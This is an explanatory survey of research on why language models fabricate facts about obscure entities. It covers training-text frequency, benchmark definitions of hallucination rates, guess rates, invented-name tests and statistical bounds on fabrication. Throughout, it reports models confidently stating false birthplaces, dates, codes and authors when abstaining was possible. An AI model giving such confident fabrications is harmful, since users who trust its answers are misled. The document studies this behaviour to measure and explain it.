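# Why language models fabricate most about rare entities and little-seen facts

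## Rare facts, fabrication and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. When a model has to answer a factual question from memory, without search or supplied documents, researchers call the question closed-book. Sometimes the model states a specific falsehood as fact, such as an invented birthplace or the wrong director for a film. This is usually called hallucination or, more plainly, fabrication, which does not imply intent.

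Language models answer far more reliably about famous people, places and events than about obscure ones, and many of the answers they invent are about the obscure ones. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Rare facts may appear too seldom in the training text for a model to learn them. A model may store them but fail to recall them. The tests developers use to grade models may reward guessing. The later stages of training may hardly touch rare knowledge.

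### The long tail and how researchers measure it

The poet Dante appears in books on poetry, histories of Florence, travel guides and school syllabuses. *Funny or Die Presents*, an American television comedy show, appears mainly in the small amount of writing about American comedy. Most entities (named things such as people, towns, companies and films) are about as obscure as the show, or more so. This may be because writers mention what their readers already recognise, so familiar names keep getting mentioned.

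*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes web text as roughly following a Zipfian power law. Under such a law, the number of times an entity is mentioned is proportional to 1/r^a, where r is the entity's rank by mentions and a is a constant. If a is 1, the thousandth most-mentioned entity gets a thousandth as many mentions as the first. The few entities at the top form the head, and the very many with few mentions form the long tail. The survey finds no agreed definition of where the tail begins. In the division that *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) applies to Wikipedia, 99.7% of entities fall below the head. Facts about an entity also have a long tail. For example, many documents mention Dante, but few of them name his wife.

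To study rare entities, researchers need to know how often each one appeared in a model's training text, but most developers do not publish that text. Researchers therefore use a stand-in called popularity, which they usually measure in one of three ways.

The easiest way to estimate how often an entity appears in training text is to count the views of its Wikipedia page. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced the PopQA question set, uses monthly page views because counting entities across billions of tokens takes enormous computation or gives noisy results, and because the training text of models such as GPT-3 is private. But page views measure how often people read about an entity, which may not match how often others write about it. The paper's analysis also uses only the page views of the question's subject, not those of the answer. This matters because some questions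 about obscure subjects are easy. A model can often infer a person's nationality from their name, or answer "red" to a question about a colour and be right fairly often.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested how well page views track exposure. They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training text for its Olmo models. They counted mentions of 5,000 entities of each of five types in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), then kept the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned of each type. Across all the entities they kept, the rank correlation between mentions and page views averaged 0.76. Among the least-mentioned entities it was 0.10, and among the least-mentioned locations it was slightly negative.

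Some of that drop is a statistical effect. Excluding the middle of the range inflates the overall correlation, and correlations usually shrink within a narrow range. Among the most-mentioned entities, the correlation was only 0.41. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 between page views and counts in a sample of Wikipedia text. So page views are enough to distinguish Dante from the comedy show, but they are a poor guide to which of two obscure entities appeared more often in a model's training data.

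Counting mentions in the training text is more direct, but text does not always use an entity's full name. Gottesman and colleagues point out that a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the American football team "Buffalo", "The Bills" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also returns mentions of the city and the animal. They compared string searches with an index that links each mention to a particular entity. More than 97% of the passages from the index concerned the right entity, even deep in the list of results. The figure fell to 84% for an exact search on the full name, and to 27% for a search that ignored capitals and included aliases. Counts in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, are no substitute for counts in the text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) finds a correlation of only 0.29 between an entity's count in the Wikidata graph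 and its count in Dolma, the Olmo training text. Even a perfect count of an entity's mentions does not show how many of them state the fact in question.

The third measure is more specific to the fact being asked about. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) count the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, counting either entity alone no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly, which is a good reason to prefer the joint count. Gottesman and colleagues also found that joint mentions tracked their model's accuracy better than page views did.

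Still, two names can appear in the same document without any explanation of how they are related. Kandpal and colleagues read one such document for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and about 40% did not help. The researchers also discarded every question with a count of zero, because the software had probably failed to identify the names. That is reasonable, but it also removes any question about the rarest facts, those that really were absent from the training text.

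### How developers train a model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, including two shorter follow-on stages, took about 47 of 56 days in all. The main stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the Olmo 3 models. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability p to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce −log p for the token that actually follows. After the words "Dante was born in", the adjustment makes "Florence" more probable. Nothing marks the sentence as a fact, but the model learns the fact because it helps with prediction. A fact that appears in only two documents gets very few such adjustments. A pretrained model also has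 no built-in blank response for things that were missing from its training data. Given an unknown name followed by "was born in", it still spreads its probability over tokens, many of them the names of towns.

Supervised fine-tuning trains this text-continuer to answer questions. It is part of post-training, the collective name for the later stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, summarises post-training as a long process built on three optimisation methods. For supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts (questions and requests), pair each with an answer worth imitating, and train the model to predict that answer token by token. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million such examples for the smaller Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Many prompts were repeated, and other models wrote most of the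 answers. A third of the examples came from a single collection of mathematics problems. The mix of prompts used in post-training is called its prompt distribution. Training acts directly on the model's behaviour only for prompts in that mix, so its behaviour on any other prompt depends on how the training generalises.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. In the older method, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes, people choose the better answer, and developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. If r(x, y) is its score for the preferred answer y to prompt x, and y′ is the rejected answer, the usual training loss is −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred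 answer scores well above the other. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Ettinger and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. They used 200,000 prompts and no human judges to label the pairs, because a strong model wrote each preferred answer and a much weaker model wrote each rejected one.

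In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. It produces several complete answers to a prompt, called rollouts, and a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward. In Olmo 3, a mathematics answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, while a second language model grades chat answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, then makes rollouts with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model has nothing to learn from, so Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups from the training batch. They used 104,869 prompts at this stage, covering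 mathematics, coding, following precise instructions, and general chat.

### Counting fabrications

How often a model is right and how often it answers anyway when it is not are separate quantities. Let the correct share, k, be the fraction of questions in some group that the model answers correctly. Let the guess rate, g, be the fraction of the remaining questions to which it gives a wrong answer, where it could have given a partial one or abstained, that is, declined or said that it did not know. The fraction of all questions that end in a fabrication is then

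fabrications per question = (1 − k) × g.

Neither k nor g describes what goes on inside the model. Lucky guesses count towards k, and g includes wrong guesses as well as wrong answers to which the model assigned high confidence.

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about head entities and 20% of questions about tail entities, with a guess rate of 0.8 for both. Suppose more training then cuts the guess rate to 0.1 for both without changing the percentages of correct answers.

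| Questions | k | g | Fabrications per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, before | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Tail, before | 0.2 | 0.8 | 64 |
| Head, after | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Tail, after | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8 |

Before the extra training, the model fabricates eight times as often in the tail as in the head, although it is no more inclined to guess there. This difference comes entirely from k. A steep rise in fabrication towards the tail is therefore not, on its own, evidence that models are more inclined to guess about obscure things.

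The extra training removes seven-eighths of the fabrications but leaves the ratio at eight to one, because dividing the tail's figure by the head's cancels g and leaves (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.9), or 0.8/0.1. The ratio changes only if k changes or if g comes to differ between head and tail. If the training had lowered g to 0.1 for famous entities and left it at 0.8 for obscure ones, the model would fabricate on 1% of head questions and 64% of tail questions. Real training will probably also change k, because a model that declines more often will decline some questions it would have answered correctly.

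Published "hallucination rates" are hard to compare because their denominators differ. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test, define theirs as

incorrect answers / (partial answers + incorrect answers + abstentions),

which is g. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark of long conversations in which models must cite sources, use

hallucinated claims / all claims that the graders could extract and verify.

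The first denominator includes abstentions but not correct answers. The second includes correct claims but leaves out plain refusals, because they contain no claim to verify. Fan and colleagues also count a claim as hallucinated if the model's citation for it fails, even when the claim is true.

The difference is large in practice. Jackson and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Its accuracy on the same questions was 39%, so by the identity it fabricated answers to 0.61 × 0.81, or about 49%, of them. Fan and colleagues report a rate of roughly 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 without web search and 30% with it, but neither number measures how often the model answered when it should have abstained.

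The choice of denominator can even hide the difference between head and tail. For the model in the table, before its extra training, the first formula gives 80% for both. The second, with each answer treated as a single claim, gives about 8% for the head (8 wrong out of 98 answers) and about 76% for the tail (64 out of 84).

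## How accuracy and fabrication change as facts become rarer

Accuracy falls as subjects become less popular, whichever measure of popularity researchers use. But models differ in how often they guess about obscure subjects. Some decline to answer more often than they do for popular subjects, some guess at the same rate, and some guess more. The fabrication rate can therefore rise for one model and fall for another.

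### Accuracy from head to tail

In 2022, *When Not to Trust Language Models* tested ten models, the strongest of which was GPT-3, on PopQA's 14,000 questions. Each question came from a Wikidata fact and used one of 16 fixed templates, one for each kind of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, it scored 19%, only slightly better than much smaller GPT-Neo models, which scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion. Larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on subjects whose Wikipedia pages drew more than 10,000 views a month.

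PopQA's grading measures only k, the share of responses marked correct. It marks a response correct if it contains an accepted answer and wrong otherwise, so a refusal counts the same as a fabrication.

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general topics. They sorted the entities of each type by popularity and divided the list into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. For the film database IMDb, the head contained 767 titles and the tail about 7.5 million. GPT-4 correctly answered 40% of the questions about the head, 33% about the torso and 19% about the tail.

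The head and tail bands rank popularity within each subject area. GPT-4 answered only 16% of the head questions correctly in the academic area, compared with 27% of the tail questions in the general area. A researcher can be among the best known in a field and still appear in very little of the text that models learn from.

Models from 2024 had the same weakness. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, had a language model write 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages, 500 for each of ten levels of popularity. They measured popularity by harmonic centrality, which is high when many other pages lead to a page in few links. All 13 models, including GPT-4o and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, gave more correct answers about the more central pages. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, built a set of entities with controlled popularity to test longer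 answers, and report that even frontier models hallucinated about them.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), an older study of long answers, shows the steepest drop. The researchers asked models for biographies of 183 people, and human annotators split each biography into single-fact statements and checked them against Wikipedia. For ChatGPT, the share of supported statements fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in training text. Statements near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because biographies open with details that appear often in text, such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones.

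But the FActScore percentage is the supported share of what the model wrote, which is different from both k and g, the guess rate. Min and colleagues left out the biographies that a model declined to write, which were 14% of ChatGPT's and 0.5% of those from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. They reported those rates for all 183 people together, not by rarity. A model's score could therefore stay up in the tail because the model wrote less about obscure people or declined more often.

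### When two entities share a name

Some errors in the tail come from ambiguous questions. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (2021) gives the example of Abe Lincoln, the name of both a president and a musician. If a program uses the musician's database entry to write "Where was Abe Lincoln born?", the only accepted answer is the musician's birthplace, and a model that correctly gives the president's gets no credit. The reverse rarely happens, because a name without further description usually means its most famous bearer. Shared names therefore lower measured accuracy mainly in the tail. They also raise the measured guess rate, because a true statement about the president counts as a fabrication about the musician.

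Questions written by programs are especially likely to be ambiguous. *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (2024) gives the example "Who was cast in Jesus?" The paper also notes that an answer can be correct at several levels of detail, so a model that names the right county may get no credit if the database lists a town.

Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026), in *LongTailQA*, found that 8–30% of long-tail questions in popular test sets, including PopQA, refer to an entity whose name is not unique. When they used the Wikipedia knowledge graph to clarify which entity each question referred to, accuracy improved by up to 24.7%. Systems that look up documents gained significantly more than models answering from memory. This is to be expected, because a clearer name helps a search engine find the right page, but it helps a model answering from memory only if the model has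 learned something about the obscure entity.

Ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the drop in accuracy. Suppose that 30% of PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions were ambiguous and that GPT-3 got all of those wrong. Its accuracy would then be 19% on the whole group but about 27% (0.19/0.70) on the clear questions. That is still well below its 35% on PopQA as a whole, which ambiguity also lowers.

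Models also confuse namesakes even when the question makes clear which one is meant. Sun and colleagues added details such as the year of publication to their questions to tell similar titles apart. When they asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, the correct answer was Stuart Woods, but it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title.

### Which fact about the entity

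Accuracy also depends on what the question asks about its subject. In PopQA, page views predicted accuracy best for relations such as director, author and occupation, on which models did poorly overall. They were a much weaker predictor for country and sport, on which models did well even when the subject was obscure. *When Not to Trust Language Models* attributes this mostly to guessing, which also works for nationality and colour. Guessing works less well for directors, because the name of an obscure film hardly ever reveals who directed it.

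So models' 15–19% accuracy on PopQA's least popular subjects probably doesn't come entirely from knowledge of those subjects. Accuracy can also differ between two test sets with equally obscure entities if one asks more often about countries and the other about directors.

A common relation isn't necessarily easy to guess. To test the effect of commonness, Sun and colleagues sorted their 9,132 general questions by how many facts used each relation in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, instead of by entity. They found no consistent pattern across all 16 models. GPT-4 scored 43% on the common relations and 37% on the rare ones, but ChatGPT scored 19% and 22%, and Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 8.0% and 7.5%.

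This is weak evidence that the popularity of a relation does not matter. Only 522 questions fell into the common group, so a few unusually easy or hard relations could move its average. Sun and colleagues suggest that models cope with rare relations because the relations' names are self-explanatory, which is plausible. They also suggest that recorded facts with rare relations tend to concern famous entities, but they drew equal numbers of head, torso and tail entities for every relation, which should have removed most of that effect.

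A count of relations also does not measure how often a particular fact appears in text. "Director" is a very common relation, but only a handful of documents may name the director of an obscure film. Kandpal and colleagues' joint counts come closer to measuring this.

### How often models guess

Sun and colleagues told each model to reply "unsure" when it was not confident, and counted those replies separately from wrong answers, so g can be calculated for each band. They also counted partly incorrect answers as wrong, which makes these values slightly higher than g as defined earlier.

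| Model | k, head / torso / tail (%) | g, head / torso / tail (%) | Fabrications per 100 questions, head / torso / tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40 / 33 / 19 | 39 / 30 / 20 | 23 / 20 / 16 |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 / 13 / 6 | 36 / 38 / 41 | 30 / 33 / 39 |
| Vicuna 13B | 14 / 9 / 5 | 64 / 69 / 73 | 55 / 63 / 70 |
| LLaMA 65B | 26 / 19 / 9 | over 99 in each | 74 / 81 / 91 |

LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model without post-training, almost never replied "unsure", so all of its extra fabrication in the tail comes from lower accuracy. Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 13B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations, fabricated more in the tail partly because their accuracy was lower there and partly because they were somewhat more likely to guess when they lacked the correct answer.

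GPT-4 shows the opposite pattern. Its accuracy and guess rate both halved between head and tail, and it fabricated fewer answers. On questions about films, it got 59% right in the head and only 11% in the tail, yet it fabricated answers to about 15% in both bands, because it replied "unsure" to most of the tail questions it could not answer. So under this prompt, GPT-4 did not fabricate more answers per question about rare entities.

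The prompt strongly affects both accuracy and the guess rate. Sun and colleagues gave each model two example questions, one with an answer and one with "unsure" as the reply. For ChatGPT, they also tried replacing the answered example with one of the same form as the question that followed. This raised accuracy in the tail from 9.5% to 15.4%, but it also doubled the guess rate, from 12% to 24%. In a separate check of 150 questions, removing the option to reply "unsure" raised the percentage of wrong answers by 13 points. A guess rate therefore depends on the instructions the model was given, and it may be quite different for someone who simply types a question.

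Bang and colleagues also measured refusals, but they define the hallucination rate as the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model did not refuse. This rate was 45% for GPT-4o, which refused 4% of questions, and 27% for Llama 3.1 405B, which refused 57%. The models' guess rates, calculated from the same figures, are about 91% and 17%. GPT-4o answered more of all the questions correctly than Llama did (53% against 32%), but it also fabricated answers to more of them (43% against 12%).

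Most of the models refused more often on obscure pages. GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo seldom refused at any level, so their guess rates must have stayed high throughout, and their extra fabrications came from falling accuracy. The share of Llama 3.1 405B's answers that were wrong stayed roughly level from the best-known pages to the most obscure. Its accuracy fell, so it must have answered fewer questions, which implies a lower guess rate on obscure pages. For example, if 27% of its answers are wrong at every level and it answers 60 of 100 questions, it gets about 44 right and 16 wrong, and its guess rate g is 16/56, or 29%. If it answers only 30, it gets about 22 right and 8 wrong, and g is 8/78, or 10%.

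### Names that do not exist

The rarest names are those that appear nowhere in the training text. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, invented 62,411 such names. They made technical terms by joining parts of different words and putting the result into an existing term, so that "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made names of events, places and creative works, such as "Battle for Wagner", by combining a common pattern with a less common phrase. They then searched the more than 2.3 trillion tokens of Dolma and discarded every name they found there.

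Nobody can correctly say when or where something nonexistent happened, so k is zero for such questions and the fabrications per question equal g. Jung and Gonen's hallucination rate, the fraction of questions on which a model does not abstain, is therefore a direct measure of the guess rate at zero popularity. (Correctly denying that the thing exists counts as abstention.)

The study tested 21 models, six of them on the full set. Those six had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and the rate at which they treated invented terms as real ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The six averaged 16.2% on questions about whether a term's subject existed and 33.4% on questions about what the term meant. A question about meaning implies that the subject exists, and many models accepted this. GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was an extreme case. At its low reasoning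 setting, it wrongly accepted 4% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but 73% when asked about place, such as where something was discovered.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception to this pattern. It went wrong on about 29% of invented entities both when asked whether they existed and when asked what they meant. Larger models were not reliably better. Alibaba's Qwen 3 mostly improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version was worse. It went wrong on 43% of questions about the location of invented entities, compared with 16% for the 14-billion version.

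Some of the rates for meaning may be too harsh. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model can work out what the term would mean if anyone used it. The grading partly allows for this by counting some guesses based on the parts of a name as abstentions. But abstentions can also contain fabrications. Jung and Gonen read 64 of them and found that 11 included false information about something related.

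They also tested whether invented names can stand in for rare real ones, which would be useful because checking answers about obscure things is slow. They chose rare concepts with at most 15 matches in Dolma and common concepts with at least 500, then compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of eight models, four types of question and two sets of names. Abstention rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare names, but only 0.322 with those for common names. When they abstained, most models expressed uncertainty or asked for context in similar proportions for rare and invented names, and in different proportions for common ones.

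These results support using invented names to rank models, but not to estimate how often a model fabricates about rare things. The correlation would be the same even if every model abstained 30 percentage points less often on rare names than on invented ones. The 64 combinations also came from only eight models, so part of the correlation may reflect some models' tendency to decline whenever a name is unfamiliar. Abstention rates alone cannot distinguish fabrications from correct answers, which are possible for rare names but not for invented ones.

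Fan and colleagues did find a difference in abstention rates when they asked models short questions about niche and invented items in five domains. In the arts and in research, the models abstained more often on the invented items. They suggest that niche items usually leave some traces in the training text, while invented ones leave none. If so, a test on invented names will underestimate how often models guess about obscure real ones.

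### Half-familiar names

Fabrication may peak at names a model half knows, if a few mentions in the training data are enough to make it answer but not enough to make it answer correctly. Suppose a model correctly answers no questions about invented names, 30% of those about half-familiar names and 90% of those about famous ones. If it guesses on 30%, 80% and 80% of the remaining questions, respectively, it would fabricate 30, 56 and 8 answers per 100 questions.

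Familiar words inside a name may encourage a model to answer, and tests by Bang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They invented one set of names by mixing words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and had language models invent another set for businesses, events and products. GPT-4o treated 66% of the mixed names as real, but only 19% of the model-generated ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 11% and 2%. The difference in subjects may also explain some of the gap, because it is reasonable to assume that an unfamiliar Latin name belongs to a real species.

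Fabrication rates in *Head-to-Tail* show no clear peak across the bands. For nearly all the models with published figures for each band, fabrications per question either rose or fell steadily from head to tail. GPT-4's rate for films was highest in the torso, at 17% against 15% in the head and tail, but with about 1,000 questions per band, a two-point gap could easily be chance. However, the bands are too broad to rule out a peak. The tail for films runs from moderately known films to ones that almost nobody has heard of, and a random sample will consist mostly of the most obscure ones.

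Popularity also affects the kind of mistake a model makes. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped LLaMA-3-8B's answers by the page views of the subject. In the least popular group, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were errors based on real associations with the subject, and 94% were other errors. In the most popular group, these figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Errors based on real associations therefore rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%. Knowing something about a subject can make this kind of error more common, even though total errors fell as popularity rose.

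Models may also tend to give famous answers. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when models erred, 40–70% of the entities they named were more popular than the correct one. If the correct answer is obscure, a random wrong answer will often be more popular too, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often that would happen.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports results on questions with two scientists as the candidate answers. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all questions, but in only 45–57% of those that models got wrong. Models also made fewer errors when at least one scientist was very famous. The paper concludes that the pull toward the wrong scientist comes from associations between a person and a particular institution, award or field, not from fame itself.

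In at least one task, rarity makes almost no difference to how often models fabricate. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested whether models could give the correct code for a medical concept in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms. It measured frequency by how often each concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. Models hallucinated codes for rare concepts only very slightly more often than for common ones. This may be because frequency in hospital notes is the wrong measure for the task. Doctors often write "asthma" but seldom add its SNOMED CT code, so a model's training data can contain thousands of mentions of the disease and very few of its code.

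## The view that rare facts are not learned because they are seen too seldom

The simplest explanation for why a model gets obscure facts wrong, as with the asthma codes, is that its training text stated those facts too seldom for it to learn them. Several experiments support this for facts that appear a few times. For facts that never appear, a mathematical argument shows that a model trained only to predict text will fabricate at a rate that researchers can estimate from its training text.

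### Accuracy and the number of relevant documents

The most direct evidence comes from Kandpal and colleagues, who used entity-recognition software to count how many documents mentioned both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. They searched five text collections, 2.1 terabytes in all, and compared the counts with models' accuracy on two standard sets of questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Smaller models were less accurate but showed the same trend.

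Two comparisons suggest that questions about rare things are not inherently harder. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a paragraph containing the answer, the models also did better on the rarer questions. This may be because questions about rare things tend to be simpler.

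They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. The first version used all of C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. For the second, they grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents each had, chose 100 from each group, and deleted every document relevant to the chosen questions, about 30% of the collection. They then trained the model from scratch on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that originally had few, because the first model did poorly on those too.

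This is good evidence that the documents cause the accuracy, at least for well-covered facts. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but that made it only slightly worse overall, probably too little to explain the drop. The experiment is less informative about rare facts, because it compares many documents with none and the first model had little accuracy to lose on rare questions. A model could also have stored some of those facts but failed to produce them when asked, as later experiments suggest.

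Adding more text of the same kind would not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared the document counts for TriviaQA questions across the five collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others. They expected even five times as much text to bring only small gains.

Larger models do better, but the improvement is slow. On questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose linearly with the logarithm of their size. Kandpal and colleagues extended that line and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who could read the relevant text, though the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵. These figures are about 6 million and 6,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the extrapolation goes far beyond the data. The forecast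 dates from late 2022, was based on models that shared the same training text, and did not account for better text or more passes through it. In 2026, Badhe and colleagues still described failures on rare knowledge as persistent, although scaling had improved average performance.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* found less benefit from model size, with little improvement on PopQA's less popular subjects. The two results may concern different degrees of rarity. Natural Questions deals mostly with popular subjects, so its "rare" questions are probably less obscure than PopQA's.

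It is hard to control how often a model sees a fact in natural text, because writers restate facts in many ways. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* by training models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on bare facts from Google's knowledge graph, each written as a subject, a relation and an object. Each fact appeared once in every pass through the data. The models needed 20 or more passes to approach their lowest error rates, whereas developers usually train language models for only one or a few passes.

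Even the largest and longest-trained model got about 5% of its roughly 6.5 million training facts wrong. The error rate fell to about 1.5% when the model always gave its most probable answer. Getting the error rate down to 5% took a model roughly ten times as large as standard guidelines recommended for that amount of text. When Hron and colleagues added facts without enlarging the model, it got more of them wrong.

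So a model has to see a fact repeatedly to learn it, and must also fit it into parameters that hold a limited number of facts. The figure of 20 passes may not apply to ordinary text, because prose states the same fact in several wordings and contexts. But a fact mentioned once in a single pass is still at a disadvantage.

### Facts that never appear in the text

Repetition and size cannot help with an arbitrary fact that is missing from the training text. All of Hron and colleagues' models got at least half of these facts wrong. They presumably inferred or guessed the ones they got right.

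Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, worked out how often such gaps should cause a model to fabricate. They consider arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from any pattern. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Unless some document records the lunch, a model cannot tell whether the sentence is true. But a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, so it can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 even if no document says so.

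The first step is to estimate how many facts the training text missed. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 does this by counting singletons, the facts that appear exactly once:

share of new statements that give an unseen fact ≈ number of singletons / n,

where n is the total number of statements in the training text, including repeats.

If a fact makes up a fraction p of all statements, the probability that it is missing from n randomly drawn statements is (1 − p)ⁿ, so on average it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the unseen share. The probability that it appears exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so on average it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the share of the n statements that are the only mention of their fact. These two contributions are almost equal for a rare fact, so when they are added up over all facts, the second share estimates the first. If a text contains 100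 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that birthday, then about 20% of further birthday statements will be about birthdays the text does not contain.

The second step uses calibration. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if, for any group of statements it produces with the same probability, that probability equals their average frequency in real text. If 20% of real statements give facts absent from the training data, a calibrated model must put at least about 20% of its probability on unseen statements. Each true unseen statement has a great many equally plausible false alternatives, and the model has no information that distinguishes them, so almost all of that 20% goes to false statements.

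A model could avoid this by repeating only statements from its training text. But it would then put all its probability on statements that make up just 80% of real text, a miscalibration of 20 percentage points. The bound allows for this:

fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − small terms.

The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as plausible falsehoods outnumber facts.

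The singletons are used only to estimate how much is missing from the text. The model may reproduce every one of them perfectly, and the fabrications that the bound predicts concern facts that appear nowhere in the text. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to fabricate about facts that usually appear more than once, such as publications. Even an uncited paper tends to appear on its authors' web pages and in several indexes. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

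The bound therefore cannot explain why BLOOM-176B correctly answered only a quarter of questions that had ten relevant documents in its training data. Hron and colleagues found that models also get some facts in their training data wrong, which fits this result better.

### The birthday example

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that answer questions and to training text that sometimes contains the reply "I don't know". As their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

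Their proof compares producing an answer with the easier task of judging one. Imagine a test in which half the answers are valid ones from the training distribution and half are randomly chosen wrong ones. Any language model can act as the judge, by accepting an answer if the probability it assigns to that answer is greater than 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. For a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, they prove that

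fabrication rate ≥ 2 × judging error − (valid answers / wrong answers) − miscalibration.

Miscalibration has a narrower meaning here than in the 2023 paper. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the answers it accepts and how often those answers occur in the training distribution.

For example, in a 365-day year, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the correct date and "I don't know". The judge accepts any answer with a probability above 1/364. Suppose that 80% of questions concern people whose birthdays the model has learned perfectly. The other 20% concern people whose birthdays never appeared in its training text, and in the training distribution the reply to such questions is always a date.

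For the unknown birthdays, the best the model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold, so the judge rejects every date. It is right to reject the wrong dates but mistaken to reject the correct ones, which make up half the test. The judging error over all questions is therefore 20% × ½, or 10%. Miscalibration is zero, because the accepted answers are the learned birthdays, which receive 80% of the model's probability and make up 80% of the replies. The bound is

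2 × 10% − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 19.5%.

The model actually fabricates on 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9% of questions. For the unknown birthdays, k is 1/365 and g is 1.

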